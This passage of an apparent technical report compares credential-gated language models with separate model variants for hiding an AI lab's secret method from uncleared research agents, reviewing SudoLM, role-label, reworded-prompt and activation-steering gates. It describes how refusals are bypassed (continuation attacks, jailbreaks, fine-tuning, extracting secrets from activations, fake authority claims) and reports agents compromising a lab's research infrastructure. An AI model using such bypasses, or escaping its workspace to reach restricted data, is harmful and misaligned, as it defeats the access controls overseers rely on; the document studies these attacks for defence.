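# Keeping Secrets from Some of a Model's Users: Credential-Gated Knowledge versus Separate Model Variants

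## Two ways to keep a secret from some of a model's users

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It makes these predictions using billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts to fit a very large body of text. The weights come to store facts from that text, and anyone allowed to question the model may be able to extract those facts. This is a problem for an organisation whose members are allowed to know different things. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that trains a code-completion model on its own repositories. Training on all of them may reveal code to engineers who have no permission to read it, but training only on code that everyone may read makes the model's suggestions worse.

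The organisation can train a gated model, a single model trained on everything and taught to reveal the sensitive material only when a key or a role signal is present. A key is a secret, most simply a string of characters in the prompt. A role signal, such as a job title, indicates who is asking. Alternatively, the organisation can train a separate variant, with its own weights, without the sensitive material and give it to uncleared users, the people or AI agents who are not allowed to see that material.

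Suppose an AI laboratory has an unpublished training method and has learned 40 facts about it, such as the right proportions for mixing two kinds of data, when in training to change a certain setting, and which obvious variations failed. A small team has clearance for all 40. The laboratory also runs many AI research agents, which are models that write code, launch experiments and read the results with little supervision. Most of these agents work on other projects and have no clearance, but they still need to run on a strong model.

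Real laboratories guard this sort of knowledge. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR, an outside evaluator, had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". Some were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

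Agents are also a significant class of user. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks without human help.

### Not knowing, and declining to say

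Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, without documents in the prompt. A laboratory could instead keep 40 short facts in a file a couple of pages long, protect it with ordinary file permissions, and add it to the prompt only when a cleared user is asking. Tiwari and colleagues leave this route aside because existing access control largely covers it, but they also argue that adding facts to the prompt isn't always enough. Long prompts cost money, and training tends to work better when a model has to absorb a lot of material or combine knowledge from many places. Facts can also end up in the weights without anyone intending it, for instance when a laboratory trains on its own code and experiment notes.

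Training usually happens in stages. Pretraining is long and expensive, and uses a huge, general body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set, and it can add knowledge or change behaviour. Refusal training is fine-tuning that changes behaviour. In a common form, the developer supplies pairs of answers to the same question, marks the refusal in each pair as preferred, and adjusts the weights to make the refusal more probable relative to the other answer.

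When asked about the data proportions in the secret method, a model that has learned them might put 90% of its probability on the right figure, to use an illustrative number. After refusal training, it might instead put 99.9% on a polite refusal. This training changes the model's answer but doesn't require the weights to lose the figure. A variant that never learned the figure spreads its probability over plausible guesses or ways of saying that it doesn't know, and has no suppressed answer.

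The two can be impossible to tell apart from a single reply. The difference appears under elicitation, which means any method of bringing out knowledge or ability that a model has but does not show. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, class refusal training as a method that restricts a model's outputs but leaves the underlying capability intact. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, objects that such a model infers the user's identity from the conversation, which the user writes and can therefore fake.

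A refusal itself also reveals information. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) formally specifies that when a request fails the access policy, a gated model's output should collapse to a distribution concentrated on refusals, such as "Sorry, I cannot tell you this." An uncleared agent that gets this reply when it asks about data proportions, but fluent help with closely related topics, learns that the proportions are sensitive.

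### The strict standard

Counting refusals on a set of test questions is weak evidence that a secret is safe, since an untested prompt may still reveal it. Non-interference, a much stricter criterion from computer security, requires that what a user with low clearance sees must not depend on the highly classified data. Tiwari and colleagues applied this criterion to machine learning, and it fits the laboratory's problem well.

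Let s be the secret that the laboratory actually holds, and t any other secret it might have held in its place (the same 40 facts with all the figures changed, say). Write pₛ(y | x) for the probability that the model gives output y to prompt x if the secret is s. The standard is then:

pₛ(y | x) = pₜ(y | x), for every output y, every pair of secrets s and t, and every prompt x that carries no credential.

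If this holds, an uncleared user can ask anything, as often as they like, and never get any evidence about which secret the laboratory has. It has to hold for every prompt, including those nobody has thought of yet. It also has to hold for the whole distribution of outputs, so a model fails if it nearly always refuses but is slightly more likely to give the right figure than a wrong one when it does answer. Tiwari and colleagues' version also covers where the output stops, because the length of a reply can carry information.

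*Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) defines the same property for groups of users, who should see no effect of data outside their collective access. This is the useful form for a laboratory with many agents, because a thousand uncleared agents pooling their answers would learn no more than one.

Differential privacy, a better-known criterion, is looser. It guarantees that a system's output will be similar, within a tolerance the developer sets, whether or not a given piece of data was in the training set. Some leakage remains, and the guarantee weakens when many related records need protection together, as is likely for facts that recur across a laboratory's code and notes. As Tiwari and colleagues point out, it also applies to all users equally. The cleared team would therefore lose the benefit of the secret along with the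 agents.

The strict standard does not promise that the right answer will never appear. A strong model may work out one of the 40 facts from published research, or guess it by luck. That is not a breach, because the model would have given the same output if the laboratory's secret had been different. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which agents had to find a training innovation to match one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the published method's gains. This is an early result for one method, so it is weak evidence about how hard any single fact would be to guess, but it suggests that withholding a good method still has some effect.

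A separate variant's weights are determined by its training data, the training procedure and some random numbers. If none of these depends on the secret, swapping s for t cannot change the weights or the model's behaviour, so the variant meets the standard. No one has to test the model to know this. Wybitul describes the unauthorised knowledge as "physically absent".

The argument requires "none of these" to be literally true, which takes some care to ensure. If the laboratory generates practice problems with the cleared team's model and trains the uncleared variant on them, the problems may pass on the secret. If it removes every public document that resembles one of the 40 facts, what is missing from the data depends on the secret. (Tiwari and colleagues describe a related problem in a system built from several modules, where the choice of which module to activate can leak training data.)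 And if the laboratory uses its secret method to train the variant, the weights depend on the method even though no document about it was in the data. Recovering a specific figure from that kind of trace looks very hard, but any such trace departs from the standard. A laboratory that wants the full guarantee would have to train the variant by a method it doesn't mind revealing.

No such argument applies to a gated model. Its weights must depend on the secret, or cleared users could not get the 40 facts out of it. So the developer needs one set of weights that produces outputs that depend on the secret when the key is present, but not on any prompt without the key. Mathematics doesn't rule out such weights, but training only approximates them, by reducing the error on a finite sample of prompts until it is small. Training doesn't make the two distributions equal even on that sample, and it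 guarantees nothing about prompts far from it. The result is an imitation of a model that lacks the secret, possibly a very good one, but only experiments can show how good.

### Four kinds of attacker

An imitation may be good enough against some people and useless against others, depending on what they can do to the model. Four levels of access matter:

- A prompter writes ordinary prompts by hand and reads the replies. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give an answer it learned in training to refuse, needs no more access than this.
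- An automated prompter has a program send the prompts, perhaps millions of them, with each reply guiding the next attempt. Sending one prompt many times also shows roughly how probable each answer is, which a single reply does not.
- A fine-tuner can train the model further on data of their own choosing and then question the result. This does not require seeing the weights, only a service that accepts data and gives access to the altered model.
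- A weight-holder has a copy of the weights, and can inspect or change any number in them with no usage limit and no log.

One design sets a user's level of capability by adjusting the weight matrices each time the model runs. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) notes that this design assumes the developer controls how the model is run, so it protects nothing once others have the weights.

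Ranking attackers by access is an old idea. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) observed that a user with full power to program a shared computer has the best tools for breaking into the rest of it. Restricting users to fixed commands reduces the threat but does not eliminate it, because they can still probe for flaws with nonsense inputs. Anderson called such an insider a "malicious user" and chose not to discuss motives. This approach suits AI agents because the laboratory need not determine whether an agent that extracted a secret was following a rival's instructions, had picked up a bad instruction from a web page, or was pursuing its task too hard.

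An internal research agent can be any of the four. It writes prompts and runs its own code, so it is an automated prompter almost by default, and OpenAI describes researchers running four or more agents at once. It may well be a fine-tuner too. OpenAI says its researchers use agents for training and evaluation runs, among other work, and the agents in Owen and Bye's test spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on their own machine-learning experiments. Whether an agent becomes a weight-holder depends on how well the laboratory separates its agents from its stored models. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that ran training. An agent that gets out of its assigned workspace may be able to reach files that nobody meant it to have. A laboratory that plans only for hand-typed jailbreaks is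 therefore prepared only for the weakest of these attackers.

### Can a learned check pass the test for access checks?

Anderson's report dealt with a problem much like the laboratory's. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one machine that held data of different classifications, but the usual practice was to clear everybody to the highest level instead. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, other programs or devices against the user's authorisation. The mechanism that does this must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test until people are sure it is correct. Anderson included the last condition because the operating systems of the day ran to more than 100,000 instructions, nearly all with unrestricted access to memory, and verifying them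 all was impractical.

With separate variants, the access check is ordinary software, possibly only a few lines long, that looks up who is asking and sends the request to the cleared or uncleared variant. Every request goes through it, as long as there is no other way to reach the cleared model. Protecting the check from tampering is difficult but familiar security work. The weak point is the cleared variant itself, because anyone who copies its weights has the 40 facts. The short argument about the uncleared variant doesn't address that risk.

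The gated model's check is too large to read and prove correct, because it is a tendency spread over the same billions of weights that do everything else. Whether the check is always invoked is less clear. The weights run on every prompt, but no separate step checks for a credential before a fact is retrieved, and a successful jailbreak is a prompt on which the learned refusal failed to occur. Someone who can only send prompts cannot tamper with the check, but someone who can fine-tune the model can, because fine-tuning changes the weights that contain it.

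The laboratory could verify each user's identity in ordinary software and have that software insert the role signal, so that nobody could claim a false role through the official channel. This would help with only half of the check, because the model's response to the signal would still be learned.

Anderson's report also lists the trap door among the dangers of shared systems. This is a hidden way in that a programmer plants and a collaborator later opens by typing a unique string of characters. A key in the prompt has the same structure, and in *SUDOLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) deliberately design theirs as a backdoor trigger, an input pattern that switches a model to behaviour it otherwise hides. The key differs from a trap door in who planted it and why, which matters to the laboratory but not to an attacker looking for the string.

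Anderson's test is whether anyone can know in advance that a check will hold against a person trying to beat it, so a system can fail the test without leaking. Anderson noted that, according to security staff, the shared computers of 1972 disclosed secrets by accident less often than people handling paper did, but still considered them indefensible against a deliberate attack from inside. A gated model could likewise keep its secrets through months of ordinary use, then reveal them to the first agent that tries to extract them.

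## Training a model to answer only when a secret key is in the prompt

SudoLM, which Liu and colleagues presented at a computational linguistics conference in 2025, is a simple gated model. Its key is a short string of gibberish that an authorized user puts before the question.

The developer first divides the model's knowledge into privileged knowledge, which is for cleared users only, and public knowledge, which is everything else. The privileged knowledge can be a whole subject, such as medicine, or individual facts. The laboratory would need to select individual facts, so that its 40 facts would be privileged and everything else the model knows about training models would stay public.

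Next, the developer generates the key. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The developer picks ten of these numbers at random and converts them to text, producing a jumble of fragments from several languages. Because the jumble has no meaning, it shouldn't change the sense of the question, and nobody is likely to type it by accident.

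Cleared users put the key in the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the user's own message. When Liu and colleagues instead trained a model with the key in the user's message, the model treated the key as text to translate and tried to identify the languages.

### One secret in the training data

Suppose one of the 40 facts is that the secret method mixes web text and code in the ratio 70 to 30 (an invented figure). The developer writes training examples that each contain a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer:

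| Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| The key, then "What data mix does the method use?" | 70% web text, 30% code | A refusal |
| The same question without the key | A refusal | 70% web text, 30% code |
| "Why do developers train models on code?", without the key | A helpful explanation | A refusal |

The refusals come from a list of ten stock apologies. The public question is there to stop the model from refusing everything. The secret figure appears in both examples about the data mix, so the developer has to show the model the figure even while training it to withhold that figure.

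The model then goes through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of training on pairs of answers. For a privileged question with the key, the loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is:

L = −log σ( β log [f(y₊ | k, x) / f₀(y₊ | k, x)] − β log [f(y₋ | k, x) / f₀(y₋ | k, x)] )

- x is the question and k is the key.
- y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one.
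- f(y | k, x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and f₀ is the same probability in a frozen copy from before this training began.
- β sets how heavily a change from the frozen copy counts.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Each ratio measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since the start of training. The loss therefore falls when the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's. For public questions the formula is the same without k, and the total loss is the sum of the two parts. The published formulas have no separate term for privileged questions asked without the key, but the description of the training data includes such questions, and the formula without k fits them if y₊ is the refusal.

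Before training, f and f₀ are equal, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose the model initially gives 90% of its probability to the right data mix and 0.1% to a refusal. If training on prompts without the key raises the refusal to 99.9% and cuts the right data mix to 0.09%, the loss on that example drops to about 0.22 with β at 0.1.

As with ordinary refusal training, the loss can fall this far without the model losing the figure. Here the model can't reach that loss by forgetting the figure, because the example with the key requires the same weights to keep the right answer likely whenever the ten tokens come first. The model instead learns to give the figure only when the key is present.

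### How well it worked

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three open models, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, Llama 2 with 13 billion, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. In one experiment, the privileged knowledge was all of medicine. The researchers used about 7,320 questions that patients had posted on an online forum, with doctors' replies, and held back a fifth for testing. They used GPT-4 to write 1,000 non-medical questions as the public set.

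The other experiment is closer to the laboratory's problem. It uses TOFU, a dataset with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. No model could have learned about these authors in pretraining, so the researchers first fine-tuned each model on all 200 until it had memorised them. They then made 20 of the authors privileged and left the other 180 public.

Access-control accuracy is the share of test questions on which the model correctly chose between a detailed answer and a refusal. GPT-4 scored the quality of the medical replies against the doctors' own. Answer quality on TOFU is the ROUGE-L score, which measures how much of the reference answer the reply reproduced and has a maximum of 1. "Plain fine-tuning" means a model trained on the same material with no gate.

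| Task and model | Access-control accuracy | Privileged questions answered without the key | Answer quality with the key | Answer quality, plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 2 7B | 99.70% | 0.75% | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| Medical, Llama 2 13B | 100% | 0% | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| Medical, Llama 3 8B | 99.80% | 0.5% | 92.5 | 91.8 |
| TOFU, Llama 2 7B | 96.09% | 17% | 0.933 | 0.947 |
| TOFU, Llama 2 13B | 98.13% | 1% | 0.958 | 0.963 |
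| TOFU, Llama 3 8B | 94.75% | 11% | 0.976 | 0.983 |

Cleared users lose almost nothing. With the key, answers are slightly better than plain fine-tuning gives on medicine and slightly worse on TOFU.

General ability also holds up fairly well. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 scored 65.2 originally and 63.9 after the medical version of SudoLM. Plain fine-tuning on TOFU's invented authors lowered the score to 62.7, and the TOFU version of SudoLM lowered it further to 61.3 without the key, so memorising the facts reduced the score more than adding the gate did. On MT-Bench, which grades open-ended replies out of ten, Llama 3 scored 7.52 after plain fine-tuning on TOFU and the same after SudoLM without the key.

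The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because they combine refusals with a much larger number of easy cases. The TOFU test has 4,400 items: 3,600 public questions, 400 privileged questions with the key, and the same 400 without it. A model with no gate, which answers everything, scores 90.91%, so a score of 94.75% is only 3.84 percentage points better.

The paper doesn't report the rates of keyless answers in the table, but they follow from its other figures. Llama 3 gave detailed answers to 3,812 (95.30%) of the 4,000 items that called for one. These made up 98.88% of all its detailed answers, so it gave about 43 that it shouldn't have, which must have been to the 400 privileged questions without the key. Llama 2 7B gave about 69 such answers, even though its overall accuracy was higher than Llama 3's.

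The 11% figure is an upper estimate of how often the model revealed the secret, because a detailed answer isn't always correct. But if the laboratory's gate did no better, an uncleared agent that asked about each of the 40 facts would get a detailed answer on about four of them.

The medical gate probably leaks less because its boundary is easier to learn. Medical questions look different from other questions, whereas a question about a privileged author differs from one about a public author only in the name. The laboratory's facts would have the same problem, since they would resemble thousands of public facts about training models.

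### What ordinary questions leave out

All these results come from tests that used polite, direct questions. The medical test used questions that were not in the training data, but Liu and colleagues describe no held-out set for TOFU. The 400 privileged questions in the TOFU test therefore seem to be the ones from training, which should be the easiest for the gate to catch.

The paper tests only one attack, guessing the key, which failed every time. That result is hard to reconcile with the about 43 answers Llama 3 gave without a key. The paper doesn't test jailbreaks or fine-tuning, although *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* identifies fine-tuning as a structural weakness of every design that puts the credential in the prompt.

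*Chain-of-Authorization* provides some of the missing evidence on jailbreaks. It rebuilt SudoLM as a baseline for its own method and tested it with several kinds of attack, using questions about biological, chemical and computer-security hazards. For users without valid permission, most attacks had little effect, and those that relied on persuasion succeeded less than 5% of the time. Results for attacks that placed rules on the wording of the reply varied far more by model, with success rates of 99.86% for Qwen3-1.7B, 66.12% for Mistral-7B and 7.89% for Llama 3 8B.

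This is weak evidence about SudoLM itself. The rebuilt version used a set of permission labels instead of one random secret key, and it answered badly even for authorised users. On the same hazard questions, the version based on Llama 3.1 8B got 24.35% right, about chance for four-option questions, compared with 68.16% for plain fine-tuning. The researchers also counted any reply without the word "Sorry" as a successful attack, so a rule about wording could produce a success without revealing any secret. The results suggest that the refusal is brittle on some models, but they can't show how much an attacker would learn.

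### A backdoor put to protective use

SudoLM installs its key with the training method an attacker would use to plant a harmful backdoor, but the key unlocks useful answers that the developer wants some people to have. Liu and colleagues took the idea from earlier protective backdoors, such as hidden responses that let a developer recognise a stolen copy of its model.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, treat SudoLM as one case of a general scheme in which a model detects a trigger and responds with a desired behaviour. They trained access-control triggers into four models, using 200 triggered and 200 ordinary examples for each. Three of the four models gave the privileged style of reply every time the trigger was present, Gemma-2-9B did so 82% of the time, and none did so without it. Training took a few minutes on one graphics processor, and as few as 10 to 20 triggered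 examples made the trigger work almost every time in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

So the switch can be installed easily and reliably. But Li and colleagues were checking for a change in the form of the reply, such as an opening line confirming that access was granted. They found no such change when the prompt lacked the trigger, but this doesn't show that a determined user would fail to get a hidden fact.

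The researchers also trained the models further on unrelated material, as a developer might in a routine update. The triggers often kept working after training on general instructions but could weaken after training on code. When something failed, it was usually that the trigger stopped working, which would lock out cleared users without exposing anything to the others. A laboratory that regularly updates its models on code would need to keep checking that its key still works.

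A backdoor is hard to find because normal use doesn't trigger it. For the same reason, a developer who wants to certify a gate may never notice other strings or phrasings that also open it.

Every uncleared user also sends prompts to weights that contain the secret. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports experiments on models trained to conceal something, in one case a single word. The researchers could extract secrets from the models' internal states, the numbers a model computes on the way to its reply, even when the reply didn't reveal the secret. The signal was sometimes ambiguous, and it was often missing when the question was direct, because a model can refuse without first retrieving the fact. But the fact was still in the weights, and a different question might bring it out.

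### One key and two levels

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the design's key is fixed, which is awkward when credentials need frequent updates, and that there are only two levels of access. If a researcher with the key left, the laboratory would have to train the model to accept a new key and ignore the old one. Once the laboratory had a second secret project with a different team, the same key would give access to both sets of facts. Liu and colleagues also list having tested a single base model as a limit, although their results cover three from the Llama family.

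Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, deal with the fixed key by moving the secret out of the main model and into adapters, small sets of extra weights that attach to an unchanged base model. They train one adapter on the full private data and another on the same data with personal details masked. A small router picks an adapter based on the prompt's first token, and it picked correctly every time in their tests. To revoke a key, the developer replaces the stored numbers that represent its token and retrains only the router. Requests without a key go to the adapter trained on masked data, so this design is already partway to using a separate variant.

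Adding more keys to one model is harder. He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) object in *Locket* that password-style locks require the developer to repeat the fine-tuning for each new client and each new locked feature. Triggers can also interfere with one another. When Li and colleagues put four kinds of trigger into one model, the triggers worked well in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but the access-control trigger became much less reliable in Gemma-2-9B.

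Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, reports better results with separate keys for general, coding and mathematics requests. On two small models, the right key unlocked at least 91% of prompts and a wrong key at most 10%. However, the quality tests used only about 20 examples each. Also, when a request has no key, ordinary software returns a fixed block message without running the model, so that part of the protection doesn't depend on anything the model has learned.

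The rebuilt SudoLM in *Chain-of-Authorization* did badly with several access levels. Its labels stood for biology, chemistry and computer security, and in one test each user held a valid label for the wrong subject. Even without an attack, the models failed to refuse 79% to 100% of these requests. The range was 4% to 18% for users with no valid label, so the models seem to have learned to check whether a user had a valid label, but not whether it matched the subject.

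## Role signals, and how prompting gets past them

Organisations mostly grant access by job. A manager can read whatever their team can read, and a salesperson can't open the personnel files. A gated model can follow rules like these if it receives a role signal instead of a secret key. Ordinary software logs the user in, so the provider knows who is asking. The provider must then pass the user's role to the model in a form that the model will act on and the user can't fake.

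### A role label in the prompt

The simplest way to tell a model the user's role is to write it in front of the question. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) does this with a line such as "Position: 1.2", where 1 is the chief executive and 1.2 is someone who reports to the chief executive. Software adds the line and users can't edit it, though they can type an imitation in their own message. Each role may see everything the roles beneath it may see.

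The researchers invented two companies with 20 roles each. In one, the chief executive supervises the other 19 directly, and in the other, four department managers are in between. They prepared two sets of questions for each company. For the first, they sorted general-knowledge questions from Dolly, an open collection of instructions and answers, into clusters and assigned each cluster to a role. Some of the resulting rules were arbitrary. For example, the chief executive may ask for the name of Amsterdam's largest train station, but the head of human resources may not. For the second, GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions for each job, with invented answers, such as what the latest security scan found.

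The researchers turned each question into four training examples. In two, the question comes from a role with permission, and the model learns to answer. In the other two, it comes from a role without permission or one that doesn't exist in the company, and the model learns to refuse. The researchers trained six open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on 6,000 examples per dataset.

The results are poor for a system that has to guard secrets. When requests came from a real company role that lacked permission, models that wrote full answers wrongly granted 24% to 34% of them on the Dolly questions and 30% to 50% on the company questions. An uncleared agent in the laboratory would be in the same position as these roles. The models also refused 17% to 23% of requests from people with permission on Dolly and 5% to 15% on the company questions. They did better against roles from outside the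 company, refusing at least 97% of requests on Dolly and 76% to 96% on the company questions.

A wrongly granted request doesn't always leak a secret. GPT-4.1 mini judged only whether each reply granted or denied access, and half of the test questions were new to the model being tested. When the answer to a new question was an invented company figure, that model could only make up a figure of its own. The percentages therefore measure wrong access decisions, and the share of real secrets leaked would be lower.

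The models also often answered requests with invalid role labels. The researchers corrupted some role strings, writing "01.02" or "one.two" for "1.2", and counted a refusal as the right response. The answer-writing models refused only 40% to 67% of these requests. An ordinary permissions table would have refused them all because the labels didn't match. When the researchers replaced the numbers with job titles, the share of requests wrongly granted fell from about 26% to 19% on average, but the share of corrupted-role requests refused also fell, from 51% to 27%.

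Almheiri and colleagues then put false claims of authority, imitation role lines or orders to ignore the policy in front of 100 forbidden requests. They tested these on a simpler model, a version of Llama 3.2 3B that only outputs a decision to grant or deny. It resisted 70% of the requests, and 87% after training on similar ones. Training raised resistance from 51% to 83% on one of the four datasets, but only from 69% to 70% on another. The training and test attacks were also of the same types, so 87% is probably optimistic for a type of attack that the developer hasn't thought of.

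Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, found a similar weakness in models that write database queries, where a policy lists the tables and columns each role may read. They scored refusals with F1, which penalises both missed and unnecessary refusals and has a maximum of 1. A fine-tuned Mistral model scored 0.93 on the collection of databases it had trained on and 0.66 on an unfamiliar one. Without fine-tuning, a system in which a second model checked each query against the policy before it ran scored 0.82 to 0.85 on the unfamiliar collection. The laboratory's check would be harder, because a database query names the tables it will read, while a question to a language model doesn't name the facts in the weights that the answer will draw on.

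### A signal hidden in the wording

A label sits in one place, and a user can type a rival label next to it. Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *sudoLLM*, spread the signal over the whole question instead. (Despite the name, their system is separate from SudoLM, the design with a secret key.)

The provider sets aside the 500 most common words, which any question may use. It randomly splits the tokens for less common words into two halves, one for cleared users and one for uncleared users. When a user asks a question, a small language model rewords it using the common words and the half assigned to that user's group. The large model receives only the reworded question, which the user never sees.

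A language model chooses each token by giving every candidate w a score, ℓ(w), and turning the scores into probabilities. To keep the rewording within the right half, the software changes the scores:

ℓ′(w) = ℓ(w) if w is in the permitted vocabulary, and ℓ(w) − k otherwise.

Because probabilities depend on the exponential of the score, setting k = 10, as Saha and colleagues did, lowers the odds of a forbidden token against a permitted one by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A forbidden token can still appear if no permitted token fits nearly as well. In one of their examples, about a property that two kinds of magnetism share, the cleared version has "essential" where the uncleared version has "necessary", and a person would see nothing odd in either.

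The rewording barely affects how well the questions can be answered. OpenAI's o1 model answered 89.2% of a set of exam questions correctly in their original wording, 88.6% in the cleared wording and 88.4% in the uncleared wording.

Saha and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini on 2,000 medical and 2,000 legal questions in both wordings, training them to answer the cleared wording and refuse the uncleared one. They added 2,000 trivia questions that the models should answer for everyone. Afterwards, both models refused every new question from the same medical and legal forums in the uncleared wording.

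Unfamiliar questions were harder for the smaller model. GPT-4o refused all the medical exam questions in the uncleared wording, but GPT-4.1-mini refused only 63.8% from one exam set and 56.6% from another. It did better on law, refusing 98.0% and 87.2%. The signal clearly helps, since a GPT-4.1-mini fine-tuned on the original wording refused less than 1% of the same medical questions. But the signal indicates only who is asking, so the model still has to recognise which questions are medical. The laboratory's model would have to pick out 40 facts from thousands of similar-looking public ones.

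Saha and colleagues also tested a continuation attack, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of a forbidden answer, as if the model had already begun it, and asks the model to go on. The attacker only needs to be able to send prompts. The attack succeeded about 0.5% of the time against the GPT-4o version, compared with 7% to 21% when GPT-4o had only written instructions about whom to refuse. Against the GPT-4.1-mini version, it succeeded 23% to 44% of the time, depending on how many words the attacker supplied.

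When the researchers ran the attack on GPT-4o with questions in the cleared wording, it succeeded 93.3% of the time. So the model responds to the hidden signal, and the protection depends on uncleared users never getting the cleared wording through to it. The researchers argue that publishing the method and even the vocabularies would do no damage, because the provider rewords whatever the user sends.

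This suits a short question better than the prompts of a research agent, which contain code, error messages and tables of results. Rewording a program can break it. If the provider left those parts unchanged, text that the agent controls would reach the model directly. Saha and colleagues tested only ordinary questions and one kind of attack, so their 0.5% isn't an estimate of what a persistent agent could achieve.

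### Steering the model's internal state

The provider can also send a signal that never appears as text, so the user cannot type a competing one. Software that runs the model can change its activations (the internal numbers it computes while producing a reply) according to the user's permissions.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, start from the observation that the same question produces recognisably different activations under different permissions. For each permission they average the activations over a set of sample questions, and call the result an anchor. When a user asks something, their method (AAAC for short) measures how far the activations are from the anchor for that user's permission. If the distance is small, the model answers as usual, and if it is very large, the model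 refuses. In between, the software adjusts the activations h:

h′ = h + α(c − h) − β Σⱼ (cⱼ − h)

Here c is the anchor for the user's permission and the cⱼ are the anchors for permissions the user lacks. With the chosen values α = 0.6 and β = 0.02, the first term moves the activations 60% of the way towards the user's anchor, and the second pushes them slightly away from the others.

The method needs no fine-tuning. The researchers tested it on three open models, with questions for five company departments and attacks in which the user pretended to have another role. The attacks succeeded 8% to 10% of the time with the method, compared with 28% to 31% when the access rules were only in the system prompt and about 90% when there were no rules. Replies took 10% to 25% longer.

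Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, made the adjustment more precise. They compared activations with and without a permission in the system prompt and found that the differences lay mostly along a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 dimensions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT therefore learns a small matrix R that picks out such directions, giving z = Rh, and changes only that part:

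h′ = h + α Rᵀ(Wz + b − z)

W and b are small sets of numbers that the method learns separately for each permission, while the main model's weights stay fixed.

In the test, the prompt contained a whole hospital record, and the model had to leave out whatever the user's role and level didn't allow. Without rules, the models leaked restricted information about 97% of the time. Rules in the system prompt reduced this to 9.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 42.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and PERMIT reduced it to 0.0% and 2.5%, respectively. When the prompt also contained orders to ignore the rules or pose as an administrator, Llama 3.1 8B leaked 1.0% of the time with PERMIT and 14.0% with rules in the system prompt.

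These leakage rates are very low, but they were measured on secrets in documents, which software can simply leave out of the prompt. The laboratory needs a gate for parametric knowledge, and the hospital test doesn't show whether PERMIT can suppress that. The attacks were also simple, and Sun and colleagues say that their method offers no formal guarantee and that stronger, adaptive attackers may get through. Users can't set the activations directly, but the activations still depend on what users write. With AAAC, for example, an automated prompter could search for wordings whose activations land close enough to the right anchor that the software doesn't intervene.

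### Why refusals give way

If the laboratory used any of these signals, its 40 facts would still be in the model's weights. To extract one, a prompt would only have to get past the model's refusal, which is often easy.

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

In the earlier example of the secret data mix, refusal training cut the probability of the right answer from 90% to 0.09%. Training could do this by changing only the first few words of the model's response. Suppose the model now opens with an apology 99.9% of the time, but otherwise continues as it did before training and gives the right figure 90% of the time. The probability of the right answer is then 0.1% × 90% = 0.09%. This model looks very safe on ordinary questions, but an attack that gets it past the apology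 brings the probability back to 90%.

There is evidence that real models take this shortcut. Saha and colleagues cite work by Xiangyu Qi and others, who found that changing only the probabilities of the first few tokens can make a model without safety training look safe. They suggested that models with safety training probably rely on the same shortcut. The continuation attack tests this idea directly by supplying the start of an answer where the model would otherwise have begun a refusal. When GPT-4.1-mini had only written instructions, the attack succeeded 60% of the time with a five-word opening and 92% with a hundred-word opening.

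With sudoLLM's rewording, GPT-4.1-mini showed the opposite pattern, and success fell from 44% at five words to 23% at a hundred. Saha and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the model's learned tendencies to continue a text naturally and to refuse harmful requests. With ordinary safety training, the model has to judge from the request whether the user means harm, and a clever prompt can disguise that. The hidden signal gives it a clearer reason to refuse, so the refusal is harder to bypass, though the answer remains in the weights.

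### How much effort the strongest models demand

The models in these experiments are small or old, and the companies with the most advanced systems spend far more on preventing jailbreaks. The best public evidence on those systems comes from people who try to jailbreak them, including those at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

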